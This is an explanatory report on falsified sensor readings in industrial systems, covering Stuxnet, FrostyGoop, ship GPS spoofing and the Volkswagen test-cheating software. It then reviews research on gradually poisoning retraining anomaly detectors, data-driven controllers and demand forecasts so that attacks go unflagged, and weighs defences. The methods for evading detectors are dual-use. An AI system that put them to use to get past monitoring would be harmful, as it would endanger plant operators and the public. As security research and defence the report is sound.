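Langner found that the later version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay old readings, though many accounts say it did. It suspended the legitimate program, so any screen showing the speed would have kept displaying the last value in the controller's memory. This would also have misled operators, and it took far less effort.

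Langner cautions that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected or how much damage it did. The controllers came from Siemens, not from Stuxnet's makers. But Langner infers that the earlier version probably arrived on an engineer's portable computer or in a configuration file on a USB stick. If so, the attackers used the access of the people who maintained the plant.

If Natanz had been training a model on its records, the replay would have hidden the attack from the model but would not have given it wrong values for normal operation. The loop would also have been fairly easy to find in an archive, since real pressure readings contain noise and almost never repeat exactly every 21 seconds.

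Unlike the false readings at Natanz, which hid damage, those in the Ukrainian city of Lviv caused it. On 22 January 2024, attackers struck a company there that heated more than 600 apartment buildings. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes the attack using details from Ukraine's security service and concludes that the attackers used a malicious program called FrostyGoop. All three writers work for Dragos, which sells security monitoring to industrial companies.

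The attackers sent commands over the network that made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements. According to SecurityWeek, the controllers reported that the water was hot when it was not. As a result, according to a Dragos infographic, the equipment that supplies heat did not switch on. The company took almost two days to recover, and residents went without heating in temperatures below freezing.

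The deception mainly affected the control system. The operators lost sight of what was happening because the attackers had replaced the controllers' software with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on. At Natanz, operators would instead have seen a convincing false picture.

Graham and colleagues do not suggest that the controllers' manufacturer was involved. The attackers may have got in nine months earlier through a flaw in an internet-connected router, which the company had not properly separated from its heating controllers. The controllers accepted commands in Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol from 1979 that has no built-in way to check who is sending them.

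The attack shows that someone can write false values into working controllers and that the controllers will act on them. It is weaker evidence that anyone could do so unnoticed for months, which poisoning a training set might require, because thousands of people noticed this attack within hours.

### False positions at sea

The most widespread falsification of readings today affects ships. Signals from GPS and other navigation satellites are very weak, so a transmitter on land or in the air can overpower them with counterfeits, causing nearby receivers to calculate the wrong position. This is called spoofing, whereas jamming blocks the signal and leaves the receiver without a position.

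A ship also broadcasts its position to others through its Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that international rules require on large vessels. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) used these broadcasts to make the first global measurement of spoofing at sea, in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. They searched the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 for ships that seemed to move impossibly, such as by jumping several kilometres or exceeding 60 knots, and then for places where many ships did so at once. They found 31 such zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. In total, 2,663 ships reported impossible movements for more than 31,000 hours.

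The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after spoofing shifted its apparent position, and it was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues had found the same spoofing pattern there in January.

The problem has since grown. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. It counted more than 1,100 in the Middle East Gulf alone during the first two weeks of the Iran conflict, which began on 28 February 2026. Its figures include jamming, so they are not directly comparable with those of Raymaker and colleagues. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* also reports roughly 1,100 ships, some of which appeared to be at airports or over a nuclear power plant. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz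 Strait Tensions Escalate* described about 120 ships that seemed to be in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, reporting speeds of nearly 50 knots. The article attributes this to jamming, but a jammed receiver would normally report no position, so spoofing seems more likely.

Spoofing deceives a ship's receiver and crew, and the ship's transponder then broadcasts the false location. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, the navigation expert Todd Humphreys explains that other ships and receivers along the coast pick up that location too. A captain may therefore have a screen full of ships that are somewhere else. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the errors also complicate the work of maritime intelligence firms and energy analysts, who use the broadcasts to follow cargoes.

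This field case comes closest to data poisoning, because archives of ship positions now contain many false records that a company has to find and remove before training a model on them. The contamination is probably accidental. Raymaker and colleagues hypothesize that ships near Gaza were caught in interference meant for air defence. Nothing suggests that the people behind the false positions, or the attackers at Natanz and Lviv, were trying to influence what a model learned.

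In their measurement at sea, Raymaker and colleagues ignored errors of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and anything that affected only one ship. They did this to avoid mistaking faults for attacks, and they describe their results as a lower bound. A similar search of other kinds of equipment would miss someone who made a single instrument slightly wrong, because the error would look like an ordinary fault.

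### A manufacturer that cheated a test

A large manufacturer can hide deliberate misbehaviour in its own product, as Volkswagen did. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold approximately 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

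Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test from readings the car already had, including steering wheel position and speed. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The software mainly deceived the regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but buyers also got dirtier cars than the tests implied. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

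In the Volkswagen emissions case, the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars changed their emissions during tests, so this was not sensor spoofing. The motive was also commercial, and Volkswagen was not a geopolitical rival. But the case shows that a manufacturer can ship hundreds of thousands of products that behave one way under test and another way in use, and hide this from a well-resourced regulator for years. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks. An operator that accepts a crane or an inverter after a fixed set of tests is in much the same position as the EPA was before then, since the supplier usually knows the tests in advance.

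## Can falsified readings blind an anomaly detector that keeps retraining?

The false readings at Natanz and Lviv deceived people and controllers. An anomaly detector can guard against such deception. If a sensor suddenly reports that a full tank is nearly empty, the detector should flag the reading because it does not fit the others. But a detector that keeps learning from recent data may also learn from false data. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that someone who falsifies readings gradually enough can train a detector to accept a later attack, but they have also found many conditions under which this fails.

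### How the detector decides

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests a common kind of industrial detector built around an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. The detector's autoencoder trains on normal data, so it rebuilds normal readings accurately and unusual ones badly.

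At each moment, the detector compares the rebuilt value x̂ with the reported value x for every sensor, pump and valve it follows. The largest of these gaps is the residual:

r = max |x̂ − x|

The detector then checks a short time window, such as the last ten time steps, and raises an alarm only if every residual in the window is larger than a fixed threshold.

Suppose a water tank's detector has a threshold of 5 centimetres and a window of three readings. Residuals of 8, 2 and 9 centimetres do not set off the alarm because 2 is below the threshold, but residuals of 8, 7 and 9 do. The window keeps brief spikes from causing false alarms, and the threshold determines how large a lasting error can go undetected.

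An attacker who wants to report a false level can keep the error under 5 centimetres, which limits the damage, or try to change the model's predictions by getting false readings into its training data. If the model learns to predict the false level, the residual shrinks and the alarm does not go off.

### Why operators retrain, and what gets in

Retraining corrects for drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two sets of readings that researchers collected from the same test plant at different times. The plant had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older readings was useless on the newer ones until it was retrained. They also describe a model that predicts the flow of material in an industrial boiler and needs retraining because the boiler's feeding process is not standardised.

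If an operator retrained on everything in the historian, the detector would learn to treat past faults and attacks as normal. A sensible precaution is to leave out any data that set off an alarm, and Kravchik and colleagues assume that the operator does this. This keeps out large false readings but admits small ones. In the tank example, a sensor that reads 4 centimetres too high causes no alarm, so its readings enter the next training set and the model's predicted level rises. A slightly larger error will then cause no alarm either. After enough rounds, a reading that would have set off the alarm at the start may no longer do so.

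How fast falsified readings can shift a retraining detector depends on how many past readings it keeps. A simple detector averages its past readings and raises an alarm when a new one is more than T from that average. If it starts with n readings and never discards any, a new reading at the edge of the allowed range moves the average by T/(n + 1). After m such readings, the average has moved by about T × ln((n + m)/n). To move it by 3T, the total record must grow about twentyfold, since e³ is roughly 20. If the detector started with one year of accurate readings, the attacker would need another 19 years.

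If the detector retrains on only the past year's readings, the same shift takes about 20 months, because the accurate readings drop out as the false ones arrive. Both figures are the shortest times an attacker could achieve against this simple detector. A short training period helps the detector keep up with a changing plant but also makes it easier to mislead.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyzes a detector of this type mathematically. It concludes that an attacker with no outside constraints can poison the detector effectively, but that constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. It considers two: a cap on the attacker's share of the data and a cap on the false alarms the poisoning may cause. The cap on false alarms is realistic in most plants, because staff would investigate a detector that kept raising them. The cap on the share of data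 may not hold if a rival made the sensor.

### Gradual poisoning on an internet backbone

Some of the earliest measurements come from internet traffic rather than industrial equipment. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The data came from Abilene, a research network with 12 sites across the United States that recorded the traffic on its links every five minutes.

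The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. On Abilene, four patterns were enough. The detector raised an alarm when the residual, the traffic these patterns did not account for, was large. It retrained every week.

The attacker controlled one site and planned to flood a particular route later. During the training week it sent useless traffic along that route so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not falsify the measurements, reasoning that a site reporting false figures would contradict its neighbours and be exposed. In this respect their attacker was weaker than a company that makes the sensor.

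After training on clean data, the detector missed about 4% of simulated attacks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an early account, reports that this miss rate doubled when the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 4%, and reached 24% with 10% more traffic. In the fuller study, the miss rate with 10% more traffic was 28%. It was 38% when the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know. With 20% more traffic, the detector did little better than guessing.

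The poisoned data in these tests made the detector more likely to classify readings as normal. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack that instead made a spam filter block 40% of legitimate mail. Spam messages full of ordinary words had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the filter's training set.

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the team also tested an attacker who spread the increase over several weeks. They called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, the slower approach needs much less extra traffic and takes only moderately longer. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) describes a similarly named attack on systems that estimate distances between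 computers on a network.

When the attacker raised traffic on the attacked links by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all attacks after three weeks. Achieving the same result in a single week would have required an increase of about 18%. With growth of 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% of attacks after three weeks. With growth of only 2% a week, it took about ten weeks for the detector to miss more than half.

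Before each retraining, the detector discarded any five-minute period that had set off its alarm, but this did little to stop the poisoning. When traffic grew slowly, the detector rejected only about 5% of the poisoned data. When traffic grew by 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but within about a month the detector was itself contaminated and its rejection rate had fallen to the same level.

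These multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no drift. The researchers had six months of real Abilene traffic, but it changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. They considered stable data the best case for the detector, so they expected it to be vulnerable on real data too. But real data would make the attack harder, because natural changes could undo some of the poisoning, and the simulation could not measure that effect.

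The same study offers a defence, also called Antidote. The original detector relied on variance, which a few extreme values can distort, so Antidote uses a measure based on medians instead. For example, the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 have a median of 10, but the one extreme reading raises their average to 20. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold with medians and allows for large residuals being more common in real traffic than the original method assumed.

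Antidote performed almost as well as the original detector on clean data. On poisoned data, it missed roughly half as many attacks for the same amount of extra traffic. It did better still against slow poisoning. When traffic grew by 1% or 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks. When traffic grew faster, the share of missed attacks rose for a few weeks and then fell, because Antidote detected more and more of the poison and excluded it from training.

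A median is reliable only while most of the readings are accurate. An outsider who adds traffic to one route in a large network is unlikely to falsify more than half of them, but a rival that controls the only sensor on a machine can do so easily.

### One false sensor in a water plant

Physical equipment might be harder to poison than internet traffic, because a false reading has to fit the physics of the plant. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this on recordings from a small working water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The recordings contain 51 readings per second over eleven days, and researchers attacked the plant in 36 ways during the last four.

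Kravchik and Shabtai tried to poison an autoencoder so that it would miss ten staged attacks, each of which falsified a sensor. They could not hide any of the attacks at full strength. After weakening them, they could hide four, one of which needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model defeated the poisoning in three of the four cases, and halving the threshold was enough for the fourth. They concluded that detectors based on a plant's physics are harder to poison than models in fields such as image recognition. They suggested this was because physical data have a strong internal structure and the models were small, so changing what a model accepted in one case disturbed its behaviour on normal data.

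In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, however, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported successfully poisoning detectors like these. The 2022 study extended the tests to more data and is the closest published test of whether a rival could poison a detector through its own sensors.

In both papers the attacker controls a sensor but cannot get into the protected network behind it, so the controller and the detector receive the same false values. In earlier studies the attacker could often send different values to each, which makes the attack easier but requires much deeper access. A company that makes or services the sensor already has the access the two papers assume.

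Plants often install spare sensors in case one fails. Kravchik and colleagues point out that these may not protect against a deliberate attack, because related sensors are usually in the same place, have the same protection and commonly come from the same supply chain. This applies directly to a port or utility that buys all its instruments from one rival. In their experiments, though, the attacker could falsify only one sensor at a time.

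The attacker had to poison the detector with false readings without setting off an alarm, keep the retrained detector from raising false alarms on normal data, and make it miss the planned attack. The false readings therefore had to change gradually from normal values towards the values the attacker wanted to report.

In the 2022 study, Kravchik and colleagues used data from the Singapore treatment plant, a small water distribution system at a test site, and a simulated distribution network. They chose ten attacks that falsified a sensor, seven of them from the treatment plant. They tried two methods of poisoning and varied how many consecutive readings the autoencoder examined at a time, from 2 to 30.

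For six of the seven treatment plant attacks, at least one poisoning method worked against the detector at every input length tested. The seventh attack, in which the reported water level fell slowly, succeeded only when the autoencoder processed two readings at a time. On the two other water systems, at least one method succeeded at every input length tested.

The high detection threshold makes these results look worse for the operator than they are. Kravchik and colleagues scaled each sensor's normal range to one unit and usually set the threshold at 0.2, so the detector would overlook an error as large as a fifth of that range. On the treatment plant data, they could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing any false alarms. When they tested a threshold of 0.1 on three attacks, the attacks required more poisoning and several attempts failed.

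The 2020 and 2022 results also conflict. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai could not use poisoning to hide even weakened versions of two attacks from a model of four related signals, but in 2022, poisoning hid the same two attacks from a model of the same four signals. The most likely reason is that the studies constructed the attacks differently. The attack recordings show what the falsified sensors reported but not the true levels. In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues judged that they could not reconstruct the true levels precisely enough, so they applied the same kind of distortion to clean recordings instead. If this explains the conflict, the finding that a few extra sensors defeat poisoning may depend on details of the experiment, and operators shouldn't rely on it.

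Newer tests by Ozbek and colleagues, described earlier, also found industrial detectors vulnerable. Their attacker could add or alter training records, whereas Kravchik's had to work through a single sensor without setting off an alarm.

Some attacks on the water systems needed only one batch of false readings, while others needed dozens. In tests on artificial signals, the poison was often several times larger than the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues regard the need for so much poison as a kind of natural protection, because a human operator is more likely to notice an attacker who has to falsify readings for that long, and normal drift may undo the poisoning before the attack begins.

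### A plant that reacts

Recorded data does not change in response to a false reading. In a working plant, the controller adjusts pumps and valves in response to the false value, and the other sensors record the effects. The attacker has to make the false reading fit those effects as well. Kravchik and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark for control research. It has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable settings and 20 controllers, and it shuts down if pressures, temperatures or liquid levels leave their safe range.

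The simulated attacker wanted to make the cause of a shutdown harder to find by forcing it in a different part of the plant from the falsified sensor, after that sensor had gone back to reporting true values. Such attacks were difficult to design because the controllers absorbed small and medium errors, and large errors shut the plant down immediately, which would have exposed the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues found four attacks that worked and then tried to hide each one by poisoning the detector.

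| What the sensor did | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated a flow for 3 hours | 276 | 0 |
| Overstated another flow for 2.9 hours | 349 | 71 |
| Understated a flow for 2 hours | 73 | 0 |
| Reported one fixed flow for 1.9 hours | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, so poisoning through a single sensor hid all four simulated attacks until it was too late for alerts to help. Each attack needed 4 to 11 batches of false readings beforehand.

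To get these results, the attacker needed two predictive models as well as control of a sensor. Kravchik and colleagues trained one to predict how the other readings would respond to each false value, because without it the poisoning set off the alarm. They trained the other to predict when a false reading would shut the plant down. The same attack could cause a shutdown or do nothing depending on when it began, and earlier poisoning made the plant more likely to shut down. A badly timed batch of false readings could have stopped the plant early and revealed the attacker. To train these models, they ran the simulator many times with different false readings. An attacker can't do that with a real plant, since each trial would be a visible disturbance, and a rival that supplied only a few sensors would probably have no accurate simulation.

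The detector was also a fairly easy target. For each attack it monitored only three or four of the plant's 53 measurements and settings, and the attacker knew which ones. A detector that monitored more of them could have picked up side effects elsewhere. Kravchik and colleagues calculated the false readings in advance, recorded the plant's response, and then retrained the detector on the recording. They say their methods are too slow to calculate false readings while a plant is running. One of their two poisoning methods was too unpredictable to use on the simulated plant.

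All of these studies started with a detector trained on accurate readings, but a rival's sensor may never have supplied any. Even then, the rival would have to change the sensor's error at some point, because a constant error would not by itself hide an attack, as the motor temperature example showed.

### Does the attacker need to know the detector?

In the main experiments, the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its design and settings. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems and can gather such information. A sensor supplier might know the detector if it also sold the monitoring software, but would probably have to guess if the operator had bought or built the detector separately.

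Three further tests on artificial signals showed what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the operator's detector. In one, the detector had the same design as the attacker's copy but learned with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The study reports that successful poisoning transferred to the two other optimisers in 40% and 28% of cases, but these percentages seem to count each success twice in the total. The detailed results show 16 successful cases, of which 13 transferred to one optimiser and 9 to the other, so the rates are 81% and 56%. Poisoning therefore depends less on knowing the operator's optimiser than the study claims.

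In another test, the attacker was wrong about how many consecutive readings the autoencoder examined. Poison designed for a short sequence usually worked against a detector that used a longer one, but rarely the other way round. For this test, Kravchik and colleagues added all the false readings to the training set at once without checking whether the detector would have rejected them, so in practice some might never have reached the training set.

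The last test used a different kind of detector, a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the readings to find patterns. Poison made for the autoencoder did not hide the attack from this detector in any of the 70 settings tested. The poison reduced both detectors' residuals by about the same amount, but the convolutional network's stayed above the threshold. Combining a tight threshold with an undisclosed design may therefore protect an operator better than either would alone.

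### Three defences and their costs

Kravchik and colleagues tested three changes that an operator could make.

The simplest defense is to lower the alarm threshold. Each batch of false readings then has to stay closer to what the detector already expects, so the attacker needs more batches, and below a certain threshold the poisoning fails. If the threshold is too low, normal fluctuations set off the alarm. The treatment plant's data allowed a threshold of 0.05, but the data were clean recordings from a small test plant. A large, older plant with noisier sensors would probably need a higher threshold.

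The autoencoder can also examine more consecutive readings at a time, so that a false reading has to be consistent with more of the readings before and after it. This usually increased the amount of poison the attacker needed, and in some cases it stopped the poisoning, but many attempts still succeeded with sequences of 30 readings. Longer sequences also slightly reduced the detector's F1 score across all the attacks on the treatment plant. Kravchik and colleagues measured a score of 0.846 when the autoencoder examined one reading at a time and 0.824 when it examined 40. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

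The third defence is to run two detectors at once, one with a short sequence and one with a long sequence, and to respond if either raises an alarm, so that an attacker has to poison both. For a moderate attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed 5 batches of false readings to fool the short-sequence detector, 3 to fool the long-sequence one and 12 to fool the pair. For a slightly larger attack, the numbers were 8, 5 and 62. Running two detectors takes more computing and probably causes more false alarms, since either can raise one, but Kravchik and colleagues did not measure false alarms for the pair. They tested pairs only on artificial signals, and only pairs whose detectors shared the same basic design. Pairing an autoencoder with a convolutional network might work better still, since poison made for the autoencoder never hid an attack from the convolutional network.

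## Can falsified readings corrupt forecasts and automatic controllers?

Poisoned forecasts and automatic controllers can cause damage more directly than a poisoned anomaly detector, which only fails to warn staff about something else. A utility schedules power stations according to its demand forecast, and a controller opens valves without human approval. Researchers have falsified records so that the controllers designed from them made simulated plants unstable, sometimes without changing the results of the checks an operator would run.

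### Designing a controller from records

Engineers traditionally design a controller from a physical model, which uses properties such as a tank's size or a heater's power to predict how the plant will respond. Such a model can be expensive or inaccurate for a large plant. In data-driven control, engineers instead vary an input, such as the heater's power, record how the sensor readings change, and design the controller from that record.

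In the simplest case, the engineer fits this equation to the record:

next state = a × state + b × input + noise

The state is whatever the controller must keep steady, such as the gap between a tank's temperature and its target. The number a is the share of that gap that remains after one time step with no heater input, and b is how far one unit of input moves the temperature. The engineer finds a and b by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded states.

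Suppose that at each step, a plant's gap from its target becomes a times the current gap plus b times the controller's input, where a is 0.7 and b is 0.5. With no input, a gap of 10 degrees shrinks to 7 in one step. A controller that sets the input to −1 times the gap shrinks it to 2 degrees, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But if falsified readings make b look like 0.1, the engineer will choose a multiplier of −5 to get the same 0.2. On the real plant, the gap then goes from 10 degrees to −18 in one step, since 0.7 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.8, and to about 32 in the next. The plant becomes unstable because the controller reacts too strongly.

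### Inputs that explain nothing

Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, simulated a plant with the same values, 0.7 and 0.5. He left the sensor readings unchanged but replaced the record of inputs with random numbers that had the same statistics. Because the plant had responded to the real inputs, the substitutes were unrelated to its behaviour, and the estimate of b tends to 0 as the record grows longer.

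An operator who examined the input record separately would find nothing wrong, because its average, spread and lack of pattern would all be what the engineer intended. The operator can detect the falsification only by testing the inputs and readings together. One way is to fit the equation with and without the input and calculate an F-statistic, which measures how much the input improves the fit. If the input has no effect, the statistic averages about 1 and exceeds 5 less than one time in twenty.

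| Samples in the record | F-statistic, clean data | F-statistic, false inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 29.05 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 233.35 | 0.15 |

The difference is unmistakable with 1,000 samples. With 15, the test is much weaker, and by a rough calculation about half of unfalsified records that short would fail it too. A low statistic also doesn't prove an attack, since a jammed valve or mismatched clocks in two logs would produce the same result. Whatever the cause, the operator would know not to design a controller from that record.

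A rival that makes only the sensors could not carry out this falsification, because the operator chooses the inputs and can log them itself, but one that also makes the controller might be able to, because it would then write the log.

False sensor readings can affect the residuals, which are the gaps between the fitted equation's predictions and the recorded next states. Russo shows that falsification unrelated to the plant's own noise makes the residuals larger. Each false reading also enters the equation twice, once as the next state and once as the current one, so neighbouring residuals become correlated. Operators can test for both effects.

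He then looked for a falsification that would pass these tests. On a simulated system with four state variables and 500 samples, he found changes that considerably distorted the estimated model while the residuals, their correlations and the F-statistic all looked normal. This attacker could read the complete record and change any value in it, including the inputs. The task is harder for a sensor that falsifies each reading as it happens, because the later readings are not yet available.

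The residual test also requires the operator to know how noisy the plant normally is. If the operator learned that from the rival's sensor, the test compares the rival's data with a baseline that also came from the rival.

### Making the plant unstable

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, studied a technique that designs a controller without an equation for the plant. The engineer specifies how the plant should respond, and the technique finds the controller that best fits the recorded data and that specification. The attacker knew the technique and could read and alter the data but had no model of the plant. The data were 512 samples from a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test case in control research.

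The researchers changed the input record by at most 20% of its overall size and the sensor record by at most 5.7%. At those limits, 88.9% of the resulting controllers made the plant unstable when the engineer had used random test inputs. When the sensor record changed by only 2.3%, that share fell to 1.75%. Random noise in the input record did little harm, so the damage came from carefully chosen changes.

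When the input record was intact, at most 0.2% of simulations, or about one in 512, produced an unstable controller. An operator can therefore get a lot of protection from a trustworthy log of its own inputs, which is fairly easy to keep. But the attacker in this experiment aimed to worsen the fit rather than to cause instability directly. It could also make only small changes to the sensor readings, so the result doesn't show that false readings alone are harmless.

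In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker who changes only the sensor record can cause any controller of a common type to destabilise the real plant if it would stabilise the plant described by the false record. The attacker must be able to read both the inputs and the sensor readings, but doesn't need a model of the plant or to know how the controller is designed. The proof assumes that the plant is linear, meaning that doubling the causes doubles the effects, and that sensors measure every state variable.

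In a test of falsified readings on a simulated chemical reactor with 15 samples, the design software reported success, but the resulting controller made the reactor diverge. Moderate measurement noise did not prevent this.

The falsified readings still followed the equations of a possible plant, so they would pass a test of internal consistency. But they moved far from the true readings within a few time steps, and the gap grew exponentially. A second thermometer from another company would reveal the gap, and a check for values that the equipment cannot reach might too. The same paper proves that a weaker version of the falsification no longer guarantees instability. It also notes that engineers have a chance to notice inconsistent data when they build a model, and lose it when they design directly from data. An engineer with even a rough physical model might see that the recorded reactor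 did not behave like the real one.

### Keeping the anomaly score unchanged

An operator may run an anomaly detector on the record before using it to design a controller. The detector's score measures how badly the record fits the best of the models that the operator considers possible. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) identified a class of falsifications that never change this score, whatever the readings are. An attacker could therefore prepare the falsification in advance and apply it to readings as they arrive.

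This attacker needs far more knowledge than the one in the reactor study. They must know the plant's true equations, the design method, the detector and the typical size of the noise. They must also control every state measurement. The researchers justify these assumptions by pointing to sophisticated intruders who spend a long time inside a network. A supplier that built the whole system might know as much, but one that sold a few sensors would not.

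They tested the method on a simulated suspension system with 15 noise-free samples. In the table, the growth factor is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each time step. Below 1 the disturbance dies away, and above 1 the system is unstable. The last column shows the total change to the data.

| Falsification | Growth factor | Anomaly score | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
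| None | 0.924 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |
| Earlier method, small change | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| Earlier method, large change | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| New method | 2.674 | almost 0 | 23.2 |
| New method, milder version | 0.990 | almost 0 | 9.0 |

The attacker has to choose between keeping the changes to the readings small and keeping the detector's score unchanged. The earlier method destabilised the system with very small changes, but the detector's score rose sharply. The new method did not change the score, but it altered the readings so much that the difference is obvious when they are graphed beside the true ones. A milder version of the new method no longer destabilised the system.

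The operator would not have the true readings to plot on that graph, so general knowledge of the plant matters more. The researchers' proof assumes that the operator knows nothing in advance about how the inputs affect the plant. Engineers usually know at least that more heating makes a tank warmer, and a detector that used such facts would leave the attacker fewer options.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that if an attacker can freely change even one sensor's stored readings, some falsified records will be identical to honest records from a different plant, so no test of the data can tell them apart. For example, a thermometer that overstates every temperature by 10% produces the same record as an accurate thermometer in a plant that runs 10% hotter. Knowing that only a few sensors are false does not help unless the operator also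 knows how the sensors relate to one another.

Their proof shows that no detector can be guaranteed to find an attack. It doesn't show that operators will usually miss one, because it allows for an attacker who knows everything, which Shinohara and colleagues call unrealistic. An operator who wants guaranteed worst-case performance gains nothing from the unprotected readings and should design the controller using only the protected ones.

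They also propose a recovery method in which the controller starts with only the protected sensors. Once it has collected enough live readings, it calculates how the unprotected sensors relate to the protected ones and uses that relation to reconstruct what the old record should have contained. This requires that the protected sensors together reveal the plant's whole state and that the live readings are accurate. The method suits an operator whose database an intruder has altered. It is much less useful if the sensor itself is false, because the live readings are then as doubtful as the stored ones.

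### Poisoned forecasts

Forecasts are easier to distort, because an attacker needs no knowledge of how a plant responds. If enough of the recorded electricity demand is too high, the forecast will be too high as well. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates this with a standard regression model of demand to test a defence. It raises or lowers a random share of the past demand figures by a set percentage.

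A least-squares forecast follows the average of the readings it is fitted to, so if someone raises a random 10% of them by 30%, the forecast comes out about 3% too high. With an evening peak of 1,000 megawatts, a utility would schedule and pay for about 30 megawatts that nobody needs. If someone lowers the readings by the same proportion instead, the utility has to find about 30 megawatts at short notice.

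The defence is robust regression, which reduces the influence of figures that fit badly with the rest. It suits this attack because the tenth of the figures that are 30% too high stand out from the accurate ones. But a meter manufacturer could lower every figure by 3%, which would produce an average error of the same size without any badly fitting figures for the regression to discount.

The utility would need evidence from outside the meters to find that error. It knows how much electricity its power stations supply, so a uniform 3% shortfall would appear as lost energy. Utilities already lose some electricity in their lines and some to theft, so the extra loss might initially be mistaken for either.

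*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes an experiment in which researchers altered records of past demand, past temperatures or both. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with detectors in place. Temperature is probably easier for a utility to check than demand, since a weather service can supply independent readings.

The review also covers federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without handing over their data, which appeals to electricity customers who want to keep their usage private. Federated learning limits the harm that any one participant can do, but it gives an attacker more places to interfere. In one study, some participants sent false updates to the shared model, and the researchers proposed grouping similar updates to find the suspicious ones. If most participants had meters from the same rival,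 however, the updates from the other participants might look unusual instead.

Evasion can also distort a forecast. *INTARG* (2026) falsifies the recent readings that a trained forecasting model receives, which raised the typical error on two electricity datasets to as much as 2.17 and 2.42 times its normal level. This error may be larger than a steady 3% bias, but it lasts only as long as the false readings do. A forecasting model can also carry a backdoor, which *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) tries to defend against.

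### From a simulation to a working plant

The simulated suspension system had nothing to limit a disturbance, which becomes nearly 19,000 times larger in ten steps at a growth factor of 2.674 per step. In a real plant, a valve can open only so far, and protective equipment shuts the process down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. An unstable controller is therefore more likely to cause an unplanned shutdown, which may be expensive, than an explosion.

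The experiment closest to a working plant used a detailed digital replica of an apartment on a Stockholm campus. Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, designed a controller for its ventilation, which also heats the rooms. With clean data and a well-planned experiment, the controller kept the temperature within about 0.1 °C of the target. Small changes to the inputs and readings made it perform substantially worse. A bad controller could leave the occupants uncomfortable and waste energy, but its commands could not grow without limit because the airflow had a maximum.

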